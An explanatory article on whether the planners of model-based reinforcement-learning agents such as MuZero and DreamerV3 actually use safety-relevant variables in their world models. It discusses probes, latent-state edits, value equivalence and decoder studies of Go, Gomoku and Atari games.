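# Do model-based agents' planners use the safety-relevant state in their world models?

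## Model-based agents, safety-relevant variables and the tests for use

A model-based agent is a program that learns a model of its environment and uses that model to choose actions, or to train the policy that chooses them. Board-game programs, robot controllers and some driving systems work this way. The model often includes safety-relevant variables, which are facts the agent needs to avoid harm, such as where an obstacle is, what an opponent threatens, or how much health a character has left. A model can include such a variable without it affecting what the agent does.

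*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes a world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. The bridge over the lake shifts by one cell between training and test, so an agent that repeats its old path can fall in. Suppose that an agent in a similar world has two routes to the goal, a short one that lava covers in some episodes and a long one that is always clear. A researcher trains a small classifier on the agent's internal state, and it detects perfectly whether lava is on the short route. The agent still takes the short route, even when lava covers it. The classifier's accuracy does not explain this failure because it does not measure what the agent does with the information.

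A test for use has to name the variable narrowly enough that the safe action depends on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reran safety gridworlds with language models as the agents. In one failed episode, the agent passed below the row of lava, moved right, and reasoned that it now stood under the gap beyond the last tile. A lava tile was still directly above it, and it stepped up and took a penalty of 51 points. The agent had registered that there was lava in the room but had miscounted its own column. The variable to test here is therefore whether there is lava in the cell above the agent, not whether there is lava in the room.

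### World models, latent states and planners

A world model is a learned network that predicts one or more of the next state, reward and observation after an action. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in two steps. An encoder first condenses the agent's past observations and actions into a vector called the latent state. Given that state and a candidate action, the model then assigns probabilities to the next latent state and to the accompanying observation, reward and safety cost. The latent state is not guaranteed to keep the information needed for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can lead to the same reward prediction but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

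A rollout is a sequence of imagined future states, produced by repeatedly feeding the model's last prediction back into it with the next action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences and calls a sequence from the real environment a trajectory. The planner is the part of the agent that uses predictions or latent states to choose actions. It may be a search through a tree of possible moves, an optimiser that adjusts a whole sequence of motor commands, or a policy network that outputs an action in a single pass.

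### Planning while acting and planning in training

Agents differ in when they run their rollouts, and the phrase "uses its world model" changes its meaning accordingly.

In decision-time planning, the agent runs rollouts or a search when it chooses an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program that plans this way. One network turns recent observations into a latent state. Another predicts the reward and next latent state that would follow from a candidate move. A third estimates how well the game is likely to go from a given latent state and which moves look promising. A tree search uses these networks to run 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and the agent picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. Training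 optimizes the networks only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities, so MuZero's model is value-equivalent and can discard any information those predictions don't need. Controllers for continuous movement can rely on rollouts even more heavily. For example, TD-MPC2 predicts about 9,200 latent states per action, according to *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026).

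In training-time planning, rollouts serve only to train a policy. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. Its world model and its policy network, the actor, generate imagined sequences with a horizon of 16 steps, starting from situations the agent has already encountered. A critic network estimates the return from each imagined state, and training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that led to higher returns than the critic estimated. In the real game, the agent samples its actions from the actor "without lookahead planning".

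Many researchers call this background planning. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with decision-time planning and concluded that, in their modern versions, decision-time planning can do as well or better. An agent's type of network does not determine which kind of planning it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces the Dreamer family back to an agent called PlaNet, which planned with its latent model while acting.

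What an experiment can show depends on when the agent uses its world model's predictions. Suppose a researcher changes the reward that the model predicts for stepping into lava. In MuZero, the change feeds into the search and can alter the next move. In a fully trained DreamerV3, it has no effect on behavior, because the actor doesn't use the reward predictor to choose actions. The actor still depends on the world model's encoder and recurrent memory, which compute the latent state it takes as input. But the model's predictions about lava can have influenced the actor only during training, by shaping its weights.

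Some agents switch between planning and acting directly from a learned policy. For each decision, Fast-TD-MPC (*Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, 2026) uses either a fast policy network that imitates the planner or the full TD-MPC2 planner, and a gate sends unfamiliar states to the planner. In such an agent, a hazard could affect the choice on one step, when the agent runs rollouts, and have no effect on the next, when it doesn't.

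### What counts as using a variable

A planner uses a variable when changing that variable, with everything else held fixed, changes the action. The terms for taking this apart come from Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, a study of driving planners. Availability means that an observer can recover the variable from the agent's internal state. Authority is how much the chosen action changes when the variable changes and nothing else does. Action-side sufficiency means that the planner can produce the safe action once it receives the safety constraint directly. In slightly simplified notation, authority is

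Δ(e) = D( q(o₁, e), q(o₀, e) )

where o₁ is the observation with the hazard, o₀ the observation without it, e the rest of the input, q the resulting probability distribution over plans, and D a measure of how far apart two distributions lie.

An unsafe plan can therefore have three causes: the safety-relevant variable may be missing from the internal state, it may be present but not affect the plan, or the planner may be unable to produce the safe action even when the state clearly represents the hazard. These causes require different fixes but look the same from the outside.

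The lava case shows this with a little arithmetic. Let h be 1 if lava lies on the short route and 0 if it does not, and let the planner take whichever route scores higher:

short route = 8 − c × h

long route = 5

The weight c is the amount that lava subtracts from a route's score. With c = 10, switching h from 0 to 1 lowers the short route's score from 8 to −2, and the planner changes to the long route. With c = 0.5, the short route's score drops only to 7.5, which is still above the long route's 5, so the planner walks into the lava. The planner changes routes only if 8 − c is below 5, so c must exceed 3.

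| Situation | h in the latent state | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava, c = 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 | short |
| Lava, c = 10 | 1 | −2 | 5 | long |
| Lava, but the latent state lacks it, c = 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 | short |
| Lava, c = 0.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 5 | short |
| Lava, c = 10, planner never considers the long route | 1 | −2 | none | short |

The last three rows end in the same accident. A probe identifies the row where h is wrong. To separate the other two, a researcher can forbid the short route. If the planner then takes the long route, it was already capable of the safe action, and the lava lacked authority.

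The threshold of 3 applies only to this pair of routes. If the long route scored 7.8, any c above 0.2 would be enough, and the planner with c = 0.5 would avoid the lava. A variable can have authority in one situation and none in another, so a result from a single scene does not generalize far. Knowing that c is low also does not tell us why. The cause may be a reward that penalizes lava too lightly, a value network trained on too few examples of lava, or a search that stops before reaching the lava.

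Many planners sample their actions, so authority is a matter of degree for them. If this planner chose routes with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores, it would take the short route 95.3 per cent of the time without lava, 92.4 per cent with lava and c = 0.5, and about 0.1 per cent with lava and c = 10. At c = 0.5 the lava does have some effect, but far too little to keep the agent safe. Comparing whole distributions detects this effect, but comparing only the most probable actions does not.

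### Decodable, changes predictions, changes actions

Three tests of the agent with c = 0.5 would give different results. A probe reads h perfectly from the agent's latent state, so the lava is decodable. Flipping h lowers the predicted score from 8 to 7.5, so the lava affects predictions. The route stays the same after the flip, so the lava does not affect actions. All three results are correct, but only the last one tests whether the planner uses h.

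*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network, small enough to check by hand, in which a probe can read a value that the output doesn't use. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error for every input, but setting that unit to zero doesn't change the output.

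In real networks, probes can do well on vectors that don't affect the answer and poorly on vectors that do. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count between one and ten simple shapes. The network keeps a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector from which it produces the answer. Huang and Chang copied vectors from the run on one image into the run on another that differed by a single object. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the object patches with more than 90 per cent accuracy, yet copying those patches no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse, but copying one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probes of the summary vector passed 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, but the vector controlled the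 answer only in the final ones. Editing only where probes did well would have missed the effect of the middle-layer patches.

When an agent has a world model, the step from predictions to actions needs its own check. Wang and colleagues call a model error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation among the available plans, such as which plans are feasible, how the safest ones rank, or which action is chosen. If the model fails to track the lava, the error is decision-critical when c is 10. When c is 0.5, the same error changes one predicted score by half a point but does not change the ranking.

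### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable from a network's internal state. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can combine them in more complicated ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a high score can mislead because the probe may detect something that is only correlated with the variable, the later layers may never use what the probe reads, and a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

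Low scores are ambiguous too. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the variable is not linearly readable at that point in the network. A very expressive probe, however, recovers anything computable from the input, so it will find lava that is visible on the screen in almost any latent state that preserves the screen. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) checked whether weak probes explained cases where edits steered a language model but simple readouts found nothing. It tried again with nonlinear probes on six models and paired each probe with an identical one trained on shuffled labels, making 1,272 probes in all.

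Controls provide a baseline for a probe's score, and the best known is a shuffled label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang trained probes on control tasks with random answers, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) applies a version of this to world models. It reports each decoding error as a percentage of a probe's error on shuffled targets, so a figure of 100 per cent or more means the latent state did not help the probe.

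Probing a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture, which shuffling the labels does not. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that constructs drug-like molecules and an untrained copy of it on the same 32,054 molecules. On drug-likeness the trained network scored 0.586 and the untrained copy 0.581, and the copy came within 0.036 on every other property. Only the trained network could build good molecules, but the probe scores did not reflect that difference. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found that, once a network is wide enough, a probe reads the underlying variables from random features as well as from trained ones. Predicting the features from the variables did distinguish the two networks. The variables accounted for almost all the variation in the features of a trained,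 regularised network and about a fifth of it in a random one.

The control does not always weaken the finding. *Reason to Play* (2026) used the internal states of language models to predict brain recordings of people playing video games, and the trained models predicted the recordings 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as random copies did.

A raw-input control trains the same kind of probe on the observations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) did this for language models in strategic games. A linear predictor with access only to the game's visible features predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe of the network's internal state. It could not recover the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, which depend nonlinearly on those features, so the network had evidently done some computation of its own for these two variables. No probe score, with or without controls,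 can show whether that computation affected the choice of move.

### Editing the latent state

In an intervention, researchers deliberately change an input or an internal state and record what changes downstream. If a linear probe decodes the presence of lava from a direction in the latent space, they can subtract the state's component along that direction, move the state further along it, or swap in the component from a run in which lava was present. Any large enough change will disturb a network, so they compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

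Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a version of this comparison on a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and a probe that reads from the model's internal state whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits that state into thousands of separate features, to find which features the probe relies on. They then ranked the same features by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responds to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

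Two details make the result more convincing. Every edited answer was still a well-formed "true" or "false", so the edits had not simply broken the model. Nearly all the flips were also from true to false. In a set of 800 statements, removing the shared features turned 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared ones did, so an experimenter who checked the edits with the same probe would have judged the less effective edit more successful. The gap between the groups narrowed to 12.2 per cent against 8.5 on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had kept out of the ranking, so the order of the groups is more secure than the size of the differences.

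*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways that removing a variable can go wrong. The edit is incomplete if the network can still recover the variable afterwards, and unselective if it damages other properties that tend to accompany the variable. For the lava agent, an incomplete edit would hide a real dependence, while an unselective edit that also damaged information about the goal's position would suggest a dependence that does not exist.

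In a world model, the effect of an edit also has to persist as the model predicts later states. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a model of two colliding objects with a latent state of 192 numbers. They edited the state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, and let the model predict the next 12 steps without further edits. After edits to an object's velocity, the model predicted the motion that the new velocity should produce, and these edits passed comparisons with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. Edits to position failed the equivalent controls, which matters for work on hazards because the variable of interest is usually an obstacle's position. The experiment had no planner, so it shows that the velocity edits changed the model's predictions but doesn't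 test whether they would change an agent's actions.

### Edits that create unnatural states

Editing a latent state may produce one that no real situation would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) begin *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a geometric example, in which all the natural states of a class lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the circle's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at its top gives a state r√2 from the centre. This state is outside the circle, although each coordinate came from a natural state.

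Outside the natural states, the network may behave in ways it never does on them, as a small example shows. A state of four numbers feeds three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit's input is the sum of the first two numbers minus the sum of the last two. This is zero or negative for all four natural states, so the unit outputs zero on them.

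An experimenter who wants to turn B into A adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which changes the B state from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and fires, the other two stay at zero, and the answer flips to A. The flip runs entirely through a unit that plays no part in any natural case, so it doesn't prove that the added direction carries the class. It disappears when Grant and colleagues pull the edited state back into the region that natural A states span.

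An edit can also appear harmless and misfire later. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gave the answer A in one context and a third answer, C, in another, where the context value could not have produced C without the edit. A departure from the natural range doesn't affect the output if the following layers ignore it, but checking whether they do takes work. Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report how far their edited states stray from that range and repeat the edits in different contexts.

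If the lava agent changes its route after an edit, the planner may be using h, or it may be reacting to a latent state unlike that of any room the agent has been in. Comparing with edits in random directions is only a partial safeguard, because those edits leave the natural range in different places. Swapping in a complete latent state from a real scene with lava avoids the problem, but also changes everything else that differs between the scenes.

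### When the network stores the variable twice

An edit can also leave behaviour unchanged even when the planner uses the variable. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) explains that if two parts of the latent state hold the same information, a probe can put all its weight on one copy. An edit based on that probe then changes only that copy, while the rest of the network may rely on the other. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the planner does not use the variable.

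Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, measured this duplication in agents that have to steer around obstacles. In their grid game, a "parent" searches for a "child", and each cell has a 10 per cent chance of holding an obstacle. They split the parent's latent state of 128 numbers into halves and estimated how much information, in nats, each half carried about the eight cells around the parent. Each half carried about 0.7 nats and the whole state 0.8. If the halves had held different information, the whole would have carried 1.4 nats, so 0.6 nats of the information appears in both.

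To address this, they blanked out random parts of the state while training the probe, which forces the probe to learn every copy. They then hid all obstacles from the parent's input, and about half of the episodes ended in collisions. Next they wrote the obstacles back into the latent state by adjusting it step by step until the probe detected them. Collisions became rarer, often more so with the probes trained on partly blanked states. These agents were trained policies without a world model, but the result clearly shows authority, because changing the obstacle variable inside the agent changed where it went even though the input stayed the same.

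An ordinary edit can work despite duplication. Tucker and colleagues also found duplication in simulated cars at a road junction, where edits from standard probes worked as well as edits from the special probes.

### Changing the scene or the input

Researchers can change the scene instead of the network, using matched pairs of scenes that are identical except for the hazard. Cercola and colleagues make such pairs in a driving simulator by rendering the same site and vehicle motion with and without an obstacle in the lane. Both scenes are ordinary inputs, so they are much less likely to produce unnatural latent states.

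*Path Planning in Physically Viable World Models* (2026) reports a clear positive result from scenes of this type. A planner has to cross a model valley with a narrow central passage. It goes through the passage when the slopes hold and finds a way round when a simulated landslide from either side fills it. It is unsurprising that the landslide changes the route, because the system adds the debris to the map of occupied ground that the planner uses.

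A matched pair of scenes, one with a hazard and one without, tests the whole chain from observation to action. If the action stays the same, either the world model lacks the hazard variable or the variable doesn't affect the planner's choice, and a probe on the same scenes is needed to distinguish the two. If the action changes, the agent may be responding to a by-product of the hazard, such as a patch of bright red on a grey floor. Putting a harmless red tile in the same spot would test for this.

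The least specific test removes a whole input channel. An experimenter blanks the cameras, or deletes the record of the vehicle's recent speed, and measures how much the plan changes. This ranks the channels by how much the planner depends on them, but a blanked camera hides the lava, the walls and the goal together, so a large effect can't be attributed to the lava alone. The planner may also be reacting to the blank image itself, which may be unlike anything in the training data. A small effect may only mean that another channel carries the same information, just as a second copy of a variable can mask an edit to the latent state.

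The choice of outcome measure also matters. At the road junction, Tucker and colleagues hid all nearby traffic from one of two cars, and 86 per cent of trials still ended without a collision. Writing the other car back into the latent state raised the median figure above 99 per cent, the same as for cars with working sensors. The car with no view of traffic got through most trials because the two cars seldom entered the junction at the same time, so its collision record alone would have made it look as if it usually gave way.

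## What MuZero's learned states contain: stones, balls and ghosts

MuZero is a hard first case for these tests because its training never compares the latent state with the board or the screen. The latent state will represent an opponent's stone or an approaching ghost only if that information helps predict rewards, values or moves, or happens to survive the encoding.

### Three networks and one loss

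Schrittwieser and colleagues write MuZero's three networks as functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Here h is the representation network, g is the dynamics network and f is the prediction network. The reward is r, the move probabilities are p and the value is v. The superscript is the number of imagined steps, so only s⁰ comes directly from real observations.

To train the networks, the algorithm takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its starting point with h, and applies g K times with the actions that the agent really took. K is 5 in all of their experiments. At every step the loss compares the three predictions with the recorded outcome:

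loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uᵏ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zᵏ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πᵏ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0, …, K

In this formula, uᵏ is the reward k steps into the stretch, and πᵏ is the share of visits that the tree search gave each move at that point. The value target zᵏ is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. The last term keeps the weights θ small. In Atari, the latent state is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, which leaves plenty of room for information that doesn't help reduce the loss.

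### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such a model is good enough to plan with. Let π be a policy and v any function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator of π is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

This is the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state S′, when π chooses the action A in state s. A learned model has its own operator, T̃_π, which uses the predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

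T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

In words, looking one step ahead gives the same number in the model as in the environment for every policy and scoring function in the two sets. The predicted states need not match the real ones. As the sets grow, fewer models meet this condition, until only a perfect model of the environment does.

A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) extended the condition from a single step to the whole future. A model is properly value equivalent if every policy in Π has the same total expected reward in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when Π contains all policies, and the best policy in any of those models is also the best one in the environment. In one such model of a four-room grid world, imagined paths ran diagonally, which the environment did not allow, yet every policy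 kept its correct value.

The same paper proves that if the state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x, then a properly value-equivalent model can give y any behaviour at all. Grimm and colleagues have in mind a y such as the background of an image.

### Which hazards the loss preserves

The result also applies when y is a hazard. If two situations differ only in whether a robot's path crosses a flower bed, and the reward ignores flowers, then both have the same rewards, values and search results. A representation network therefore has the same loss whether it gives them the same latent state or different ones, so the model can leave out the flower bed. The same is true if the rules include a penalty for crossing it but that penalty never occurs in the training data.

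A hazard that ends the game is different, because it cuts off all later rewards. Suppose the value target is 8 without the hazard and 0 with it, and the hazard is present in a share q of otherwise identical situations. A model that merges the two cases does best by predicting the average, 8(1 − q), which gives a mean squared error of 64q(1 − q). At q = 0.5 the error is 16, so separating the cases greatly reduces the loss. At q = 0.01 it is only 0.63. A fatal hazard must therefore affect the value predicted by any model that minimizes the loss, but ignoring a rare one adds so little to the loss that an imperfectly trained model may still miss it.

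The trace need not encode the hazard's position, because a ghost two cells to the left and a ghost two cells to the right could reduce the value equally. Unrolling the model separates the two cases, since a step to the left has different consequences in each. To minimize the loss, the latent state has to distinguish any situations whose rewards, values or move probabilities differ within five recorded steps.

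Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified form of MuZero's loss limits the proper value-equivalence error only for the agent's own policy. Suppose the agent in the earlier example always takes the long, clear route instead of the short one that lava sometimes covers. It earns 5 with or without lava, so a model that omits the lava is still correct for that policy. But a planner that uses this model to evaluate the short route needs the missing information about lava. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this weakness in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model's value errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to take, and they grew with the number of imagined steps even for the agent's own policy.

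*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that when the model is stochastic, the value function that minimizes MuZero's value loss differs from the one a Bellman update would produce.

In a simple enough task, a model trained on rewards alone can preserve nearly all the information about the task's state. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with a latent state of only four numbers. When they plotted the latent states, the grid of positions and speeds was largely intact, though stretched in some places and squeezed in others. But the task's state consists only of position and speed, and both determine how soon the car reaches the top, so a screen with several moving objects is a harder test.

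### Turning latent states back into pictures

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, ran that test on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins, and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a fourth network, a decoder, that tries to redraw the observation from the latent state. Its error joins the training loss:

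total loss = MuZero's loss + λ_d × decoder error + λ_c × consistency error

The consistency error is the difference between the latent state that g predicts for a later step and the one that h computes from the real observation at that step. Guei and colleagues set λ_d to 1 and λ_c to 0 for the board games. The Atari images needed larger weights, so they set λ_d to 25 and λ_c to 1 for those games. They also trained an agent for each game with the decoder switched off and everything else unchanged.

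| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Picture decoded from the real position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 | stones accurate |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 | stones mostly accurate, a few false blurred ones |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 | bricks and paddle, no ball |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 4,529 | 3,733 | maze, but no moving object clearly |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 | blurred ball |

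The board-game ratings come from 200 games between the two agents, with the rating of the agent without a decoder fixed at 1,000. A lead of 89 points means winning about 62 per cent of the time. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder does not greatly affect playing strength. It is hard to draw a finer conclusion because each difference is between two training runs. Guei and colleagues also varied λ_d and λ_c in Go, and the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

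They next decoded states that the dynamics network had predicted 1, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The stones in Go and Gomoku stayed sharp for a few moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner and affected small or moving things most, including the paddle, the ball, the ghosts and the score display. In a summary plot of whole games, the decoded sequence for the board games stayed close to the true one however far the network had unrolled it. The Atari sequence stayed close when the network unrolled five steps, the length used in training, but not when it unrolled from the start of the game.

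The pictures were also worse for positions from the beginning of training, which the finished agent no longer reached. Blurred stones appeared where there were none, and ghosts, bricks and balls were missing. This matters for safety because hazards that a competent agent seldom meets are unfamiliar to it in the same way.

In Go and Gomoku, MuZero's errors in the latent state, move probabilities and value rose and fell with each turn, and were larger for the second player's moves. MuZero learns by playing both sides, so a simple lack of experience with the opponent can't explain this. When an agent plays first, its model is less accurate about the replies it has to guard against than about its own moves. Guei and colleagues did not measure whether this causes the agent to lose games.

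### The ghosts in Ms. Pacman

In Ms. Pacman, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her, and she loses a life if one touches her. The ghosts are both hazards and other agents, so they are the study's closest equivalent to safety-relevant variables. They are also among the things the decoder draws worst. It draws them as smudges in familiar positions and leaves some out in unfamiliar ones.

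The ghosts' unpredictability does not explain why they are blurred at step zero, when the ghost is on the screen that h has just encoded and there is nothing to predict. It could explain blur at later steps, because MuZero's dynamics network outputs a single next state, which has to represent both futures if a ghost might turn either way at a junction.

The agent that Guei and colleagues decoded averaged 4,529 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues report scores of 307 for random play, 6,952 for a human tester, and 243,401 for their own MuZero, which used a much larger network and 50 simulations per move instead of 18. The decoded agent had clearly learned to play, but it was much weaker than Schrittwieser and colleagues' superhuman agent, whose latent states may represent ghosts more clearly.

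### Searching beyond the end of the game

To see how imperfect states affect planning, Guei and colleagues decoded every node of a small search tree in Gomoku. MuZero's search checks move legality only at the root, so the tree contains impossible positions further down. In one node, the model places a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completes five in a row after Black has won. The decoded boards are blurred for these nodes but accurate for possible positions.

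The values remain much more accurate than the pictures. After White's late five in a row, the model still estimated that Black had won, and it grew more confident at deeper nodes. Guei and colleagues ran the model for 100 steps past the end of each of 500 games, and its values matched the true result for about the first ten steps. This is partly because the original training method, from Schrittwieser and colleagues, treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to repeat the result for up to five steps past the end.

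Such positions are common near the end of a game, and they take up more of the tree as the number of simulations rises. Long searches would be useless in the endgame if the values of these positions were wrong. The values are right, which shows that a state can be too blurred to read as a board and still contain the one fact the search needs.

### How averaging reduces errors, and when it doesn't

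The search does not rely on any single value. It scores a move by the average value of all the imagined positions that follow it. If a move's true value is μ and the i-th estimate is off by δᵢ, the average over n estimates is

μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n

Overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the average can be accurate even when individual estimates are poor. If the second term shrinks to zero, the search eventually settles on the best move, by a standard result about tree search.

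Guei and colleagues checked this by averaging values along imagined sequences of 1, 15 and 30 positions. In Go, single estimates got worse with depth, but the averages over 15 or 30 positions were far more accurate. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the model's values were consistently too high or too low by a limited amount. An equal error on every move does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking of the moves.

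Averaging over many simulations helps only if the model's errors cancel out, and errors caused by a missing hazard don't. Suppose the left corridor is worth 2 because a ghost is waiting there, and the right corridor is worth 5. A model without the ghost might value positions on the left at around 6. Averaging 400 of those values gives a result close to 6, so the planner turns left, and more simulations would only make it do so more consistently. Guei and colleagues analyzed averaging in Go, Gomoku and Pong, where the dynamics network had learned comparatively well, so their analysis doesn't cover the game with the ghosts.

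Guei and colleagues' results with different numbers of simulations fit this limit. They varied the number of simulations per move and measured each game's score as a percentage of its score at 400. Scores improved with longer searches in Go and Gomoku, stayed at the ceiling in Pong, and fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations. They suggest that value errors accumulate in very large trees. Ghosts fading from the imagined states could cause some of these errors, but the experiment doesn't separate this cause from others. The drop may also be particular to these agents, which trained with 18 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's average score over 57 Atari games peaked at around 100 simulations and then fell only slightly.

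### Why a blurred ghost may still be in the state

MuZero may use ghosts to plan even if the decoder cannot draw them precisely. In Breakout, the decoder could not draw the ball at all, yet the agent scored 359 points, about twelve times the human tester's score. The game consists of hitting the ball, so the agent's networks must have been using its position in some form. The ball covers very few pixels of a 96 × 96 picture, so a decoder can leave it out with hardly any effect on its error. Ignoring the ball would hurt the prediction network's accuracy much more, because the agent loses a life when it misses. A ghost is larger than a ball, but the same reasoning applies. The learned state could encode a ghost's distance and direction in a way that the value and policy outputs can use but the decoder has not learned to draw.

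Guei and colleagues' Breakout experiments show even more clearly that agents with better decoded pictures don't necessarily play better. With λ_d at 15 or below, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong, yet the agent with λ_d = 1 got the highest score, 384. Raising λ_d to 25 made the pictures much better but did not improve the scores.

The decoder also changes the states it is supposed to reveal, because its error is part of the training loss. An object in the decoded picture may be in the latent state only because that loss rewarded its presence, and MuZero trained in the ordinary way might drop it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had already added a similar loss to MuZero in five environments, including a small Pacman game with ghosts. Final scores hardly changed, but scores usually began to rise sooner, and in one balancing task a variant that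 had earned no reward without the loss earned some with it. The paper concludes that the added loss makes the model more faithful to the environment.

This concern is weaker for the stones in Go, which were clear at every setting, even with λ_d at 0.1, apart from some misplaced ones in a position where the rules forbid an immediate recapture. For the Atari games, a cleaner method would be to finish training MuZero, freeze it, and then train a decoder on its states. The decoder would then be an ordinary probe, with an untrained network as its control.

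### What editing a ghost would add

Even a perfect decoded picture of a ghost would show only that the planner could use that information. Guei and colleagues decode states and measure scores, but they never change a ghost and record what the agent does. A good score doesn't show that the planner uses the information either, because an agent can collect thousands of points from dots on a route that happens to be safe. MuZero also plays Atari well with hardly any search, so even skilful dodging might depend little on its rollouts.

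*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about what Atari agents notice from papers that used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. In Breakout, the highlighting around a gap in the bricks had suggested that the agent aims for gaps. When Atrey and colleagues edited the game to mirror the bricks, which moved the gap to the other side, the highlighting did not follow it in the same way. Their agents had no world model, but the same method can be applied to agents that do.

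For Ms. Pacman, an experimenter would prepare pairs of game states that differ only in the position of one ghost, for example two cells ahead of the player or far away. The agent sees the last eight frames, so the ghost needs a consistent path through all of them. The experimenter would then compare the whole distribution of search visits between the two states. A large shift away from moves toward the nearby ghost would show that the ghost's position affects the search, even if the decoder draws the ghost badly.

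The game also allows a good control, because ghosts become harmless and edible for a short time after the player eats a special pill. An agent that responds to danger should flee a normal ghost but approach an edible one in the same cell, while an agent that only avoids moving shapes would flee both.

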